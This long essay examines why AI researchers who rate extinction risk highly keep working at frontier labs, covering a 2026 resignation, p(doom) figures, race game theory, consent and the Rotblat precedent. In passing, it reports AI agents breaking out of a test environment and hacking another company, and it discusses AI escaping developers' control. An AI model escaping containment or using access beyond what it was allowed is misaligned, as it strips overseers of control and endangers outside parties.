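# Why researchers who expect transformative AI keep working, and whether personal stakes shape what they say about its risks

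## The question, and the resignation that brought it to the public

Many of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence say that it could cause human extinction, and most of them keep building it. Researchers at the leading companies have repeatedly given this warning since 2023, in interviews, open letters and resignation notices. Their warnings are hard to reconcile with their conduct. They are also hard to weigh as evidence, because the researchers know the technology better than almost anyone but have money, careers and reputations at stake.

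*Transformative AI* is AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, though surveys define it differently. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people at such work, and *alignment* is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A person's *p(doom)* is their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. A *personal stake* is anything a speaker gains or loses depending on what people believe about AI, such as pay, shares, career, standing, attention or years of life.

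### The exchange of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, before leaving the industry. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," he wrote of the two companies. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), he thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He did not call the safety work at either company fake. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he objected that the work could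 not withstand the pressure around it and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Joe Benton and Samuel Marks, two other safety researchers at the company, backed the account. Benton called it "broadly accurate", and Marks added that concern rises with seniority.

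Hubinger stayed in his job. The Next Web inferred that he still thought the reasoning about rivals justified working there, and that Coxon no longer did. In the post, Hubinger gave no reason for staying except his belief that the company was doing what it could.

Coxon's post had drawn more than 150 million views by September 10, far more than similar earlier warnings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four such warnings since 2023, some from much more senior people. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to timing, since the American public had turned against data centers that spring. He also points to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade,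 in which a claim seems more plausible as people encounter it repeatedly. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience has no bearing on whether he was right.

### What a p(doom) is

Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly one person believes something. Philosophers and statisticians often explain such numbers through choices between bets. Someone who believes an event is 10% likely should be equally willing to bet on the event or on drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten, if the prize is the same. This test doesn't work for extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the prize.

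The number also can't be calculated from past cases, as an insurer calculates fire risk from past house fires, because there have been no encounters with superintelligence. Forecasters can earn trust if about one in ten of the events they call 10% likely happen, but a single forecast of an unprecedented event can't establish that kind of record. The Next Web noted at the time that Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, not a measurement or a company forecast, and that many serious researchers put the figure far lower, some of them at effectively zero. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* adds that inside a lab "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The number still shows that Hubinger regards extinction as more than a remote possibility, but it can't support fine comparisons, such as between his 10% and someone else's 15%.

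Comparison is harder still because people attach their figures to different things. Axios collected several in the week of the resignation:

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Time span or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate, formerly of Google | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | no date |
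| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | no number | humanity permanently loses control of superintelligence, and most people could then die | if developers build it without more robust alignment |

Amodei's estimate covers more outcomes than extinction alone, so his higher figure doesn't necessarily mean he is more pessimistic than Hubinger. Christiano's warning is conditional. Someone could fully agree with it and still think disaster unlikely if they expected developers to solve alignment first or never to build superintelligence.

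A p(doom) estimate is hard to interpret without the time period it covers and the assumptions behind it. If the danger stayed the same from year to year, a 10% risk over a decade would amount to about 1% a year, or 41% over fifty years. Suppose one researcher thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it does, a 50% chance of killing everyone. Another is certain it will arrive and gives it a 10% chance of killing everyone. Both have a p(doom) of 10%, but they disagree about how likely superintelligence is to arrive and how dangerous it would be.

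Details also get lost in retelling. Coxon wrote that people in the industry believe AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which is about four years away. Hubinger endorsed the post, but his own estimate covers ten years. A photo caption in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) then described his estimate as the probability that AI "could kill humans", which would be true even if AI killed only some people.

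### What Coxon and Hubinger stood to gain or lose

Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, which vest, or become the employee's own, after a period of service. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that the period was six months and that he had worked there for four, so he left two months before he would have owned any. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the general public, and Nolan reported hopes of a listing as early as mid-October at a value approaching $2 trillion. The shares began trading on November 19, after Coxon's would have vested by his account. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reported that the market valued the company at $1.5 trillion that day.

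Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, took the researcher's lost shares as a sign that he meant what he said. He had only the prospect of shares, but anyone who expected the listing to succeed would have felt the loss. The loss also sets him apart from researchers who resigned over safety after years of service, presumably with their stock already vested.

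Coxon still had personal stakes, however. He holds equity in OpenAI, which was preparing its own offering at a reported target valuation of more than $1 trillion. It is disputed whether talk of extinction alarms regulators and customers, in which case his post lowered the value of his remaining shares, or advertises how powerful the product is, in which case the post raised it. He also won attention. He gave a round of interviews on the day he posted, and in October he confirmed that he would testify at a New York City Council hearing to which Anthropic was sending Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team. The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) that one bill before the council would pay whistleblowers part of the penalties that the city recovers from AI companies. Yet Coxon had told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic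 compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that his worry was about the future. He would have had good reason to leave that out if he had been looking for a reward or a bigger headline.

Hubinger had different incentives because he still worked for a company that was about to go public. Dina (2026) reported in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, so people who stayed could gain or lose a great deal depending on how investors reacted to remarks like his. But he was already worried before the offering. In November 2025, posting as evhub (2025), he wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models were "pretty well aligned" and that he remained very worried about future ones. He had adapted the essay from a document he wrote for colleagues at Anthropic about a month earlier.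 That was more than half a year before the company filed to go public, which makes the argument hard to explain as a pitch to investors. The essay's date cannot show whether years inside such a company shaped the belief itself.

### How observers read it

Axios reported that commentators mostly cast Hubinger's post as either a disastrous gaffe or calculated fear marketing ahead of the IPO. The two descriptions assume opposite things about him, since a gaffe of this kind means blurting out what one believes. Coxon had tried to head off the charge of marketing in his original post, and it fits him poorly because he attacked the company, left it and passed up its shares. It fits Hubinger a little better, because he still worked there, but he told prospective investors that the company had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build, which would be an odd way to market its shares.

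The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, blamed ideology instead. He thinks the researchers have AI agents in mind, which he describes as ordinary programs that prompt a language model for the next step, carry it out and repeat. Millions of software developers use such agents without alarming results. Newport sees danger in a narrow class of them, to which companies give hacking tools, a model stripped of its guardrails, few checks on what it may do, and days to run without supervision. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop work on that class with almost no effect on their projected revenue, so profit cannot explain why they persist. He offers as a guess that they hold a "technological salvation ideology", a phrase he takes from the writer Adam Becker, in which superintelligence will either heal the world or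 destroy it.

Newport's argument depends mostly on his claim about revenue, for which he offers no figures. Nolan's reporting suggests otherwise. She describes both companies as trying to win over developers and score marketing points while they prepared to go public. Customers who pay for agents also have an obvious reason to want ones that need less supervision. Newport also claims that the Anthropic researchers "declared that they have no interest in stopping", but neither Hubinger nor Marks wrote that in the posts he quotes. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Anthropic co-founders, had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

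Newport's reading has one advantage over the charge of marketing, since it does not require anyone to be lying. He accepts that the researchers believe what they say but thinks they are wrong about superintelligence, because he doubts that agents built on language models can reach it. He thinks a quasi-religious hope keeps them at work. Evidence of sincerity, such as Coxon's lost shares, therefore does not count against his reading.

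Other critics focused more on what Coxon said than on why he said it. Ian Krietzberg, a correspondent at Puck News, said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing new about their practices. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and wanted proof of specific negligence. They have a point about the companies' conduct, since a resignation by itself shows only what the person resigning believes. But Coxon's most startling claim was about what the people building AI believe, and three named employees still at Anthropic soon corroborated it.

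### What Anthropic said afterwards

Anthropic issued no corporate response in the first days, but its IPO filing soon addressed the same danger. In late September, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, reported that the company planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". When the filing became public in October, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) ranked its risk factors among the most extreme in the history of such offerings. According to The Straits Times, the company also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive.

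US securities rules require a prospectus to disclose the risks a company faces, and shareholders can sue if it omits one, so cautious lawyers might have insisted on the passage whatever the executives believed. But the passage does rule out the suspicion that Anthropic talks of extinction to the public and keeps quiet about it to investors.

Amodei gave a more personal defense in October, in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed ways the company's conduct contradicted its warnings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces both sides. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the dropping of a commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if Anthropic could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei conceded some mistakes. He answered with choices that he said had hurt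 the company commercially, such as backing SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and putting strict biological safeguards on its models. He also defended staying at the frontier as the way to raise standards across the industry. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei acknowledged a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every item on his own list. Mowshowitz himself sees no nefarious schemes there, but suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases.

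By then the argument had widened from one resignation to three questions about everyone in Hubinger's position. Why does a person who puts the chance of extinction above 10% keep working at a frontier lab, when Coxon looked at much the same facts and left? Do shares, careers, attention or hopes for their own future lead researchers to overstate or understate the danger? And how far should outsiders, who cannot see the unreleased models or the internal debates, move toward the view of someone who can?

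## Reasons researchers give for continuing to build AI they consider dangerous

Coxon and Hubinger both signed the July letter on pacing AI, six weeks before Coxon quit. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the public list of signers, saved on July 28, with 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among the signers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers wanted the tools for a slowdown only in case one became necessary. Signing did not require them to stop working, and most presumably continued.

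Their reasons for doing so overlap, and some are much better than others. The most common is that rivals would carry on without them.

### "We can't do this unless everyone does"

Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote those words beside his signature. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and that no actor was willing to stop alone. Amodei makes the same case for Anthropic as a whole. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that declining to build AI either deprives humanity of the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. Amodei wants Anthropic to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that rivals have to compete on safety too, which he calls a "race to the top". In a policy paper about 2028, Anthropic extends the argument to countries, saying that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules.

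The first of the argument's two claims is that others will continue. The evidence for this is fairly good, since employees of several competing labs say so about their own industry. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thinks American labs could coordinate with one another and that an arms race with China is the larger threat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that US labs and policymakers fear ceding the frontier to China, where freely downloadable models are catching up. But the mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. He doesn't develop the point, but it matters because a rival who fears the same disaster might agree to a joint stop.

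The other claim is that a careful lab makes things safer by staying in front. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that a country with a two-year lead could spend six months of it making its systems safe and still be ahead, whereas evenly matched rivals would face "a very bad dilemma" between safety and being dominated. The argument therefore depends on whether the leader is willing to slow down.

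Anthropic's record on slowing down is mixed. In June 2026, the company argued that if one lab paused alone, a different lab would take the lead, but the wider deliberation the moment required would not follow (Quartz, 2026). In September, Amodei proposed slowing down in three steps. Anthropic committed immediately and alone to one of them, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The other two steps would limit speed, but they require agreement first among companies in democracies and then with authoritarian governments. Evaluators can check whether a lab is keeping a promise to slow down, but they don't slow it themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay, Downes (2026) doubted that the measures were adequate to the danger and cited the company's June argument against pausing alone. Mowshowitz had already complained, in *On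 The Adolescence of Technology*, that an earlier Amodei essay amounted to a commitment to racing because others would go ahead regardless.

Labs can stop for a while when they want to. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. But the labs say they can't pause for long unless their rivals do too.

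### Why two labs continue when both would rather stop

Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. The label fits only if each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated than if both refused.

Suppose only two labs can build superintelligence, and each must either stop or continue. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if both stop, 10% if one continues and 12% if both do. If the labs cared only about avoiding catastrophe, both would stop, because a lab that stops cuts the risk from 10% to 2% if its rival also stops, and from 12% to 10% if its rival continues.

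So the labs must have another reason to continue, such as revenue or fear of what a rival would do with a decisive lead. Suppose each lab, if level with its rival, would accept 9 percentage points more catastrophe risk to lead alone, and the same increase to avoid being left behind. Lab A's score for each outcome is then minus the risk in percentage points, plus 9 if it leads alone or minus 9 if it is left behind.

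| Lab A's choice | Lab B stops | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | −2 | −10 − 9 = −19 |
| Continue | −10 + 9 = −1 | −12 |

If B stops, A gets −1 by continuing and −2 by stopping. If B continues, A gets −12 by continuing and −19 by stopping. A therefore continues either way, and so does B, which faces the same choice. Each ends up with −12, when both could have had −2 by stopping. A mutual promise to stop wouldn't help unless someone could enforce it, because each would gain by breaking it.

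The strict dilemma, however, requires each lab to be willing to raise the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 10% just to get ahead of a rival that has already stopped. Few people who signed the July letter would say they were willing to do this. If leading gains a lab only 5 points and falling behind loses it only 5, continuing alone scores −5 and stopping alone scores −15. A lab then does best by doing whatever its rival does, which game theorists call an assurance game. With these numbers, a lab should stop as soon as it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to stop.

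Labs in a strict prisoner's dilemma need penalties to make them cooperate, while labs in an assurance game mainly need good evidence about each other. Some signers seem to have the assurance game in mind. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the US and the various labs all see that the others also want to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed.

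In both versions, the risk rises from 10% to 12% when a second lab joins in. Anthropic's defenders would dispute that number because they think a careful lab working alongside a reckless one could lower the risk, say from 10% to 9%, by sharing safety research or supporting regulation. If they are right, safety alone is enough reason for the careful lab to continue as long as the reckless one does, but it should still stop if the other stops.

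Any lab can argue that someone else will build dangerous AI if it doesn't, and several have. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, that OpenAI arose partly from distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and then xAI arose from distrust of OpenAI. Each new company was meant to make the race safer, but it also added a competitor. He thinks "if we don't do it, then someone else will" helps to explain the labs' behavior but doesn't excuse it, and he compares them to a player who always defects.

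The usual reply is that some labs are more careful than others, so the argument can be sound for one and self-serving for another. That is reasonable, but outsiders need some way to tell these labs apart. Amodei's embedded evaluators might help them do that, but a company's confidence in its own good intentions does not.

### Influence from inside

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent about seven years studying the risks of advanced AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in November 2025. He explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he put the probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys the future of the human species in double digits. He wrote that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of playing an important role in that outcome, and that everyone who chose to work there should face that fact.

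He had taken a job helping to write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model, Claude, should think and behave. He thought his background suited the work and that what such documents said could matter a great deal as models became more powerful. He also wanted to see firsthand what he had been writing about from a distance, and to work with the people most likely to put alignment methods into practice. He expected to learn a lot even if he didn't stay.

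Carlsmith raises a serious objection to his own job. Most of the danger from misaligned AI probably comes from systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help with those. He gives the objection some weight but replies that models could also do terrible things while following badly written instructions, and that the distinction between obeying and disobeying may be unclear enough to matter.

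He defends Anthropic on the grounds that a frontier lab is well placed to study dangerous behavior in the strongest models, publish the results, set an example for the industry, and warn governments credibly. He thinks these benefits outweigh the company's part in speeding up the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but adds that one also has to imagine what all its staff would be doing instead. He also distrusts any hopeful story in which Anthropic does the right thing even though it cripples its business.

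Carlsmith thinks a particular person's work at the company could do more good than harm even if the company itself is net harmful. This is the claim that matters most for an individual's choice, and it is very hard to check. It depends on the person's *counterfactual effect*, the difference their choice makes compared with what would have happened otherwise. For a safety researcher, this is the risk their work removes minus the risk they add by helping the lab move faster.

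Suppose a researcher's safety work lowers the chance of extinction by 0.010 percentage points more than the next-best hire's would have. The researcher also makes the lab's models more useful or improves its reputation, which speeds up the race and adds 0.004 points to that chance. The net reduction is 0.006 points, or an expected 480,000 lives saved with 8 billion people alive. If the added risk is 0.015 points instead, the same work raises the chance of extinction by 0.005 points, an expected loss of 400,000 lives.

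Nobody can measure how much a researcher's work lowers the chance of extinction or how much harm it does, because that would mean running history again without the researcher. A published paper or a safer product is some evidence of useful work, but it doesn't show how much the chance of extinction fell. The harm is even harder to see, because much of it would happen at other companies that hurry to keep up. Researchers who want to stay and critics who think they shouldn't can therefore pick numbers that support their own view just as easily. Carlsmith suggests assuming by default that an employee will strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, then asking whether there is a good reason to think a specific job is an exception.

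Safety staff can point to some benefit from their work that offsets their part in speeding up AI development. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. A pretraining researcher has much less to offset the speed-up, and has to rely almost entirely on the claim that their lab is better than its rivals.

Carlsmith also worries that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety, which encourages groupthink and makes them less willing to criticize the company. Before joining, he negotiated the right to publish without approval on anything except his own work there, and he wrote that losing the ability to speak and write publicly would be a strong reason to leave. He also acknowledged that holding equity could distort his judgment.

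One reader commented that the post read like "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and wanted Carlsmith to lobby for an international treaty instead. Carlsmith had partly answered this already. He supports global restraints on AI development, but thinks someone also has to learn how to make the systems safe, since a pause would mostly give time for that work. He also thinks a lab can help bring about restraint, for instance by sharing evidence of danger. His argument is weaker on why he in particular would do more good inside a lab than outside one. He says much of his uncertainty is about this and declines to go through the details.

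### Whether the benefits are worth the risk

Other researchers stay because they expect AI to do enormous good. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he has personal reasons to want that. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name the highest probability of extinction they would accept in exchange for advanced AI. He calls this number a *Faust parameter* and sets his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson accepts this risk because AI might save us from some of the many other things that threaten humanity. Someone who accepted both Aaronson's limit and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would have to conclude that AI development should halt.

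Häggström warns that a limit on acceptable risk, such as 2%, makes sense only for the whole course of AI development. A company that accepts a 2% risk for one new model might accept it again for the next, and so might its competitors. After 35 such releases, the chance that humanity had survived them all would be about 49% (0.98^35).

Carlsmith doesn't think that medical and economic gains currently justify anyone developing superintelligence, given how little we know about doing it safely. He thinks this probably holds even for someone entirely selfish, because waiting a few years to learn more would make them more likely to live to enjoy the gains.

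Some rough arithmetic supports him. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence ended all death on the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. But if research during that year cut the chance of extinction by just one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives in expectation, even ignoring future generations. Amodei himself now writes that an extra year or two, used well, could "greatly reduce" the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Someone who accepts that can still look forward to AI's benefits, but can't cite them as a reason to hurry and has to return to the argument about rivals. Carlsmith likewise thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is the possibility that someone else will do it anyway.

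### Curiosity and the feeling that it will happen regardless

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, told a government hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they succeed. Geoffrey Hinton used to paraphrase the remark when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. He told the New York Times in 2023, after leaving Google, that he no longer gave that answer.

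This answer is honest and probably common, but it describes a motive and doesn't defend the choice. Carlsmith calls it a bad justification to say that others will build the technology anyway and that one wants "to be part of the action". The main problem with Oppenheimer's version is that it leaves the argument until after the technology works, which is only possible if success itself does no irreversible harm. The bomb's builders had three weeks between the first test and the destruction of Hiroshima. If the worry is that an AI system will escape its developers' control once it becomes capable enough, there may be no such interval.

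Häggström describes how three physicists working on the atomic bomb examined whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They found it very unlikely but wrote that further work was "highly desirable", and the test went ahead in July 1945. He sees a parallel in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. The company's technical report concluded that the model probably couldn't yet replicate itself and gather resources on its own, but it also called for more research.

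Curiosity often goes with a belief that discoveries are inevitable. Oppenheimer said that people find deep things in science because it is possible to find them, and Häggström pairs this with Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) noticed a similar fatalism among AI researchers in the weeks before Coxon resigned. They published warnings and then went back to building more powerful models. Thompson wrote that they would look, to an observer from the distant future, "poisoned by the conviction that they had no choice".

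People often confuse fatalism, the view that nothing one person does makes any difference, with the claim that a worse person would take their place. The second claim, if true, is a reason to stay, because the replacement would do more damage. But if fatalism is true, staying makes no difference either, so a researcher has no safety-related reason to prefer this job to any other. A fatalist also can't consistently claim to stay because of their influence inside the company.

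Individuals may also matter. One person's effect on the probability of extinction is bound to be tiny, but in the earlier example 0.006 percentage points came to 480,000 lives. Coxon had no reported management role, yet Thompson writes that dozens of politicians called for new AI safety rules in the uproar over his resignation. Those calls may not lead to a good law, and most resignations get far less attention.

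### People who never agreed to the risk

All these reasons concern what the builders think is best. Häggström asks what gives the builders the right to decide. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a rising drawbridge and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver did ask them. Häggström writes that Altman has asked few if any of the world's eight billion people before risking their lives.

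Häggström then admits that consent is hard to apply here. In medicine, each patient can refuse a treatment. But if each person on Earth could refuse a new technology, one objector could block anything that affected everybody, and the progress that made people richer would have ended long ago. If a majority decides, the minority bears the risk without having agreed to it. He therefore settles for collective consent, meaning elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. When he wrote in August 2025, he saw neither such elections nor such voters.

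A defender of the labs could answer that stopping also affects people who never agreed to it, such as patients who will die of diseases that AI might have cured. But stopping would leave those patients no worse off than if the labs had never existed, whereas a catastrophe would kill people who would otherwise have gone on living. The labs are also risking these patients' lives without asking them.

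An individual researcher can defend this work more easily than the company can. If the lab will impose the risk whether or not they work there, their work might reduce it, and the people at risk would presumably want that. This may well excuse the researcher, but it doesn't excuse the company, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that it does. He writes that a private company should never be able to expose all of humanity to such a danger, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try to build superintelligence with current knowledge. He still doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own today, because some of its competitors say they would continue whatever anyone else did. He does think a time may come when it should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

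### How responsible employees can add up to an irresponsible company

A lab with a thousand employees could carry on at full speed even if all of them wanted it to slow down and none were greedy or dishonest. Each might stay because they believe someone less worried would take their job if they quit. If the most worried employees left anyway, those who remained would be less worried on average, and the lab's next decision would meet less opposition.

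Some comments on the July letter expressed concern about competition between labs. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. His colleague Jon Wolverton thought competition was forcing all the labs to minimize their work on catastrophic risks, even though most industry leaders considered disaster uncomfortably likely. At Anthropic, Grace Atwood wrote that safety gets well-intentioned but momentary attention "before it's right back to the race again". The 70 people who commented are not a random sample, and others were less worried. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet.

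Employees can organize more easily than their companies can. Stephanie Chan of Google pointed out that antitrust rules make it harder for labs to coordinate, and Amodei agrees that companies would need government help with some kinds of agreement. Staff at different labs signed a joint letter that had more than 1,200 names by the next day. Employees who each feel replaceable are much harder to replace as a group. But the signers addressed their request to Washington and put no direct pressure on their own employers, who could slow the labs down soonest. Schulman wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

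### The physicist who left

Researchers have faced this choice before. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the Allied program to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would get one first. *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, a 2005 blog post, reproduces his explanation from 1985. He had convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was for the Allies to have one too and threaten to retaliate, and he never meant them to drop it.

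Rotblat's doubts grew in 1944. In March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. It was also becoming clear that the war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready. In *Joseph Rotblat*, a later account of his life, he recalled that he was unhappy but stayed because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Late that year he learned that they had given up long before. He resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

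Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he asked some of them why they stayed. In *Rotblat Account*, he reports that the most common reason was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed with him that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He considered all of these people a minority with a social conscience, and thought most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

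People often cite Rotblat as an example for AI researchers to follow. He accepted the argument for racing a dangerous rival and worked on the atomic bomb for as long as he thought that argument might be true. When he no longer did, he left, while his colleagues found new reasons to continue. His departure didn't stop the bomb, though he later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists together to work against nuclear weapons, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organization.

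Rotblat's situation differed from that of AI researchers in two ways. His colleagues were building a weapon to use against an enemy, and apart from the brief worry about the atmosphere, they didn't expect a successful test to kill them. Researchers who expect superintelligence to kill everyone have a stronger reason to stop than he did. But Rotblat had only one rival to watch, and he could learn that it had dropped out. A researcher at Anthropic has to think about OpenAI, Google, Meta, several Chinese companies and any new ones, and may never learn that they have all stopped. Anyone who stays because of rivals therefore needs to decide in advance what else would make them leave.

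Forty years after leaving the Manhattan Project, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

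## Whether continuing to work shows that a researcher does not believe the forecast

Critics of the frontier labs often set these reasons aside and argue that anyone who really thought AI might soon kill everyone would stop building it, so the people who carry on can't really think so. Scientists outside the labs face a similar suspicion when they keep doing work that they predict AI will soon do better than they can.

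### The case for judging by conduct

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to a statement by AI executives and researchers that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They asked whether the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe out humanity. If so, they argued, the companies' leaders should close their data centers at once and let governments take over, and researchers should stop working on safety and campaign to get rid of the systems altogether.

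Lazar and his co-authors concluded that most signatories thought runaway AI was still a way off and depended on a scientific advance that no one could predict. They didn't accuse anyone of lying. Their reading was plausible in 2023, but it doesn't fit Hubinger, who puts the risk above 10% within a decade. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, a blog post about Coxon's resignation, Goedecke describes a harsher version of the argument, made by some readers of Coxon's post, that a real believer would be bombing data centers instead of posting on Twitter.

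Continuing to work is some evidence that a researcher does not believe the forecast. Anyone can state a probability without giving anything up, but quitting means losing a well-paid job, and people usually reveal more about their beliefs when they would lose something by being wrong. If an engineer said that a bridge had a 10% chance of collapsing this year and then drove her children across it every morning, her neighbors would doubt that she meant it. The researchers' own families are at risk too, so even those with no special concern for humanity would have reason to want the work to stop.

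But the engineer can protect her children by taking another road, while a researcher who resigns is still in almost as much danger, because the lab and its rivals carry on. Fear for one's own life is therefore a weak reason to quit. Someone who believes the forecast and wants to reduce the danger has to judge whether leaving would help, and sincere people disagree about that. Goedecke adds that many researchers expect the first superintelligence to be able to stop all rival projects. Someone who believes this, and thinks their own lab could build a safe one, has a reason to work harder.

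### How much staying tells an observer

A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose that 90% of researchers who sincerely believe their warnings would stay in their jobs, and 100% of insincere ones would. The likelihood ratio for sincerity is then 0.9, which is close to 1, the value at which an observer's estimate should not change. Someone who initially thought a researcher 50% likely to be sincere should lower that to about 47% after learning that the researcher stayed.

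The result changes a great deal if fewer believers would stay:

| Share of sincere believers who would stay | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a researcher who stays is sincere, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 47% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 9% |

People who find the inference obvious are assuming something like the bottom row. We can test that assumption by looking at people whose belief is well attested by something other than their job. Carlsmith and Hubinger both wrote about the dangers well before the public argument began, and both work at Anthropic. Goedecke points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing shaped much of the AI safety movement, has been publishing such warnings since at least 2008, when the subject sounded like science fiction. These cases make the bottom row hard to defend, but they can't establish the top row, because a proper estimate would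 also have to count the easily overlooked believers who refused to take a job at a lab.

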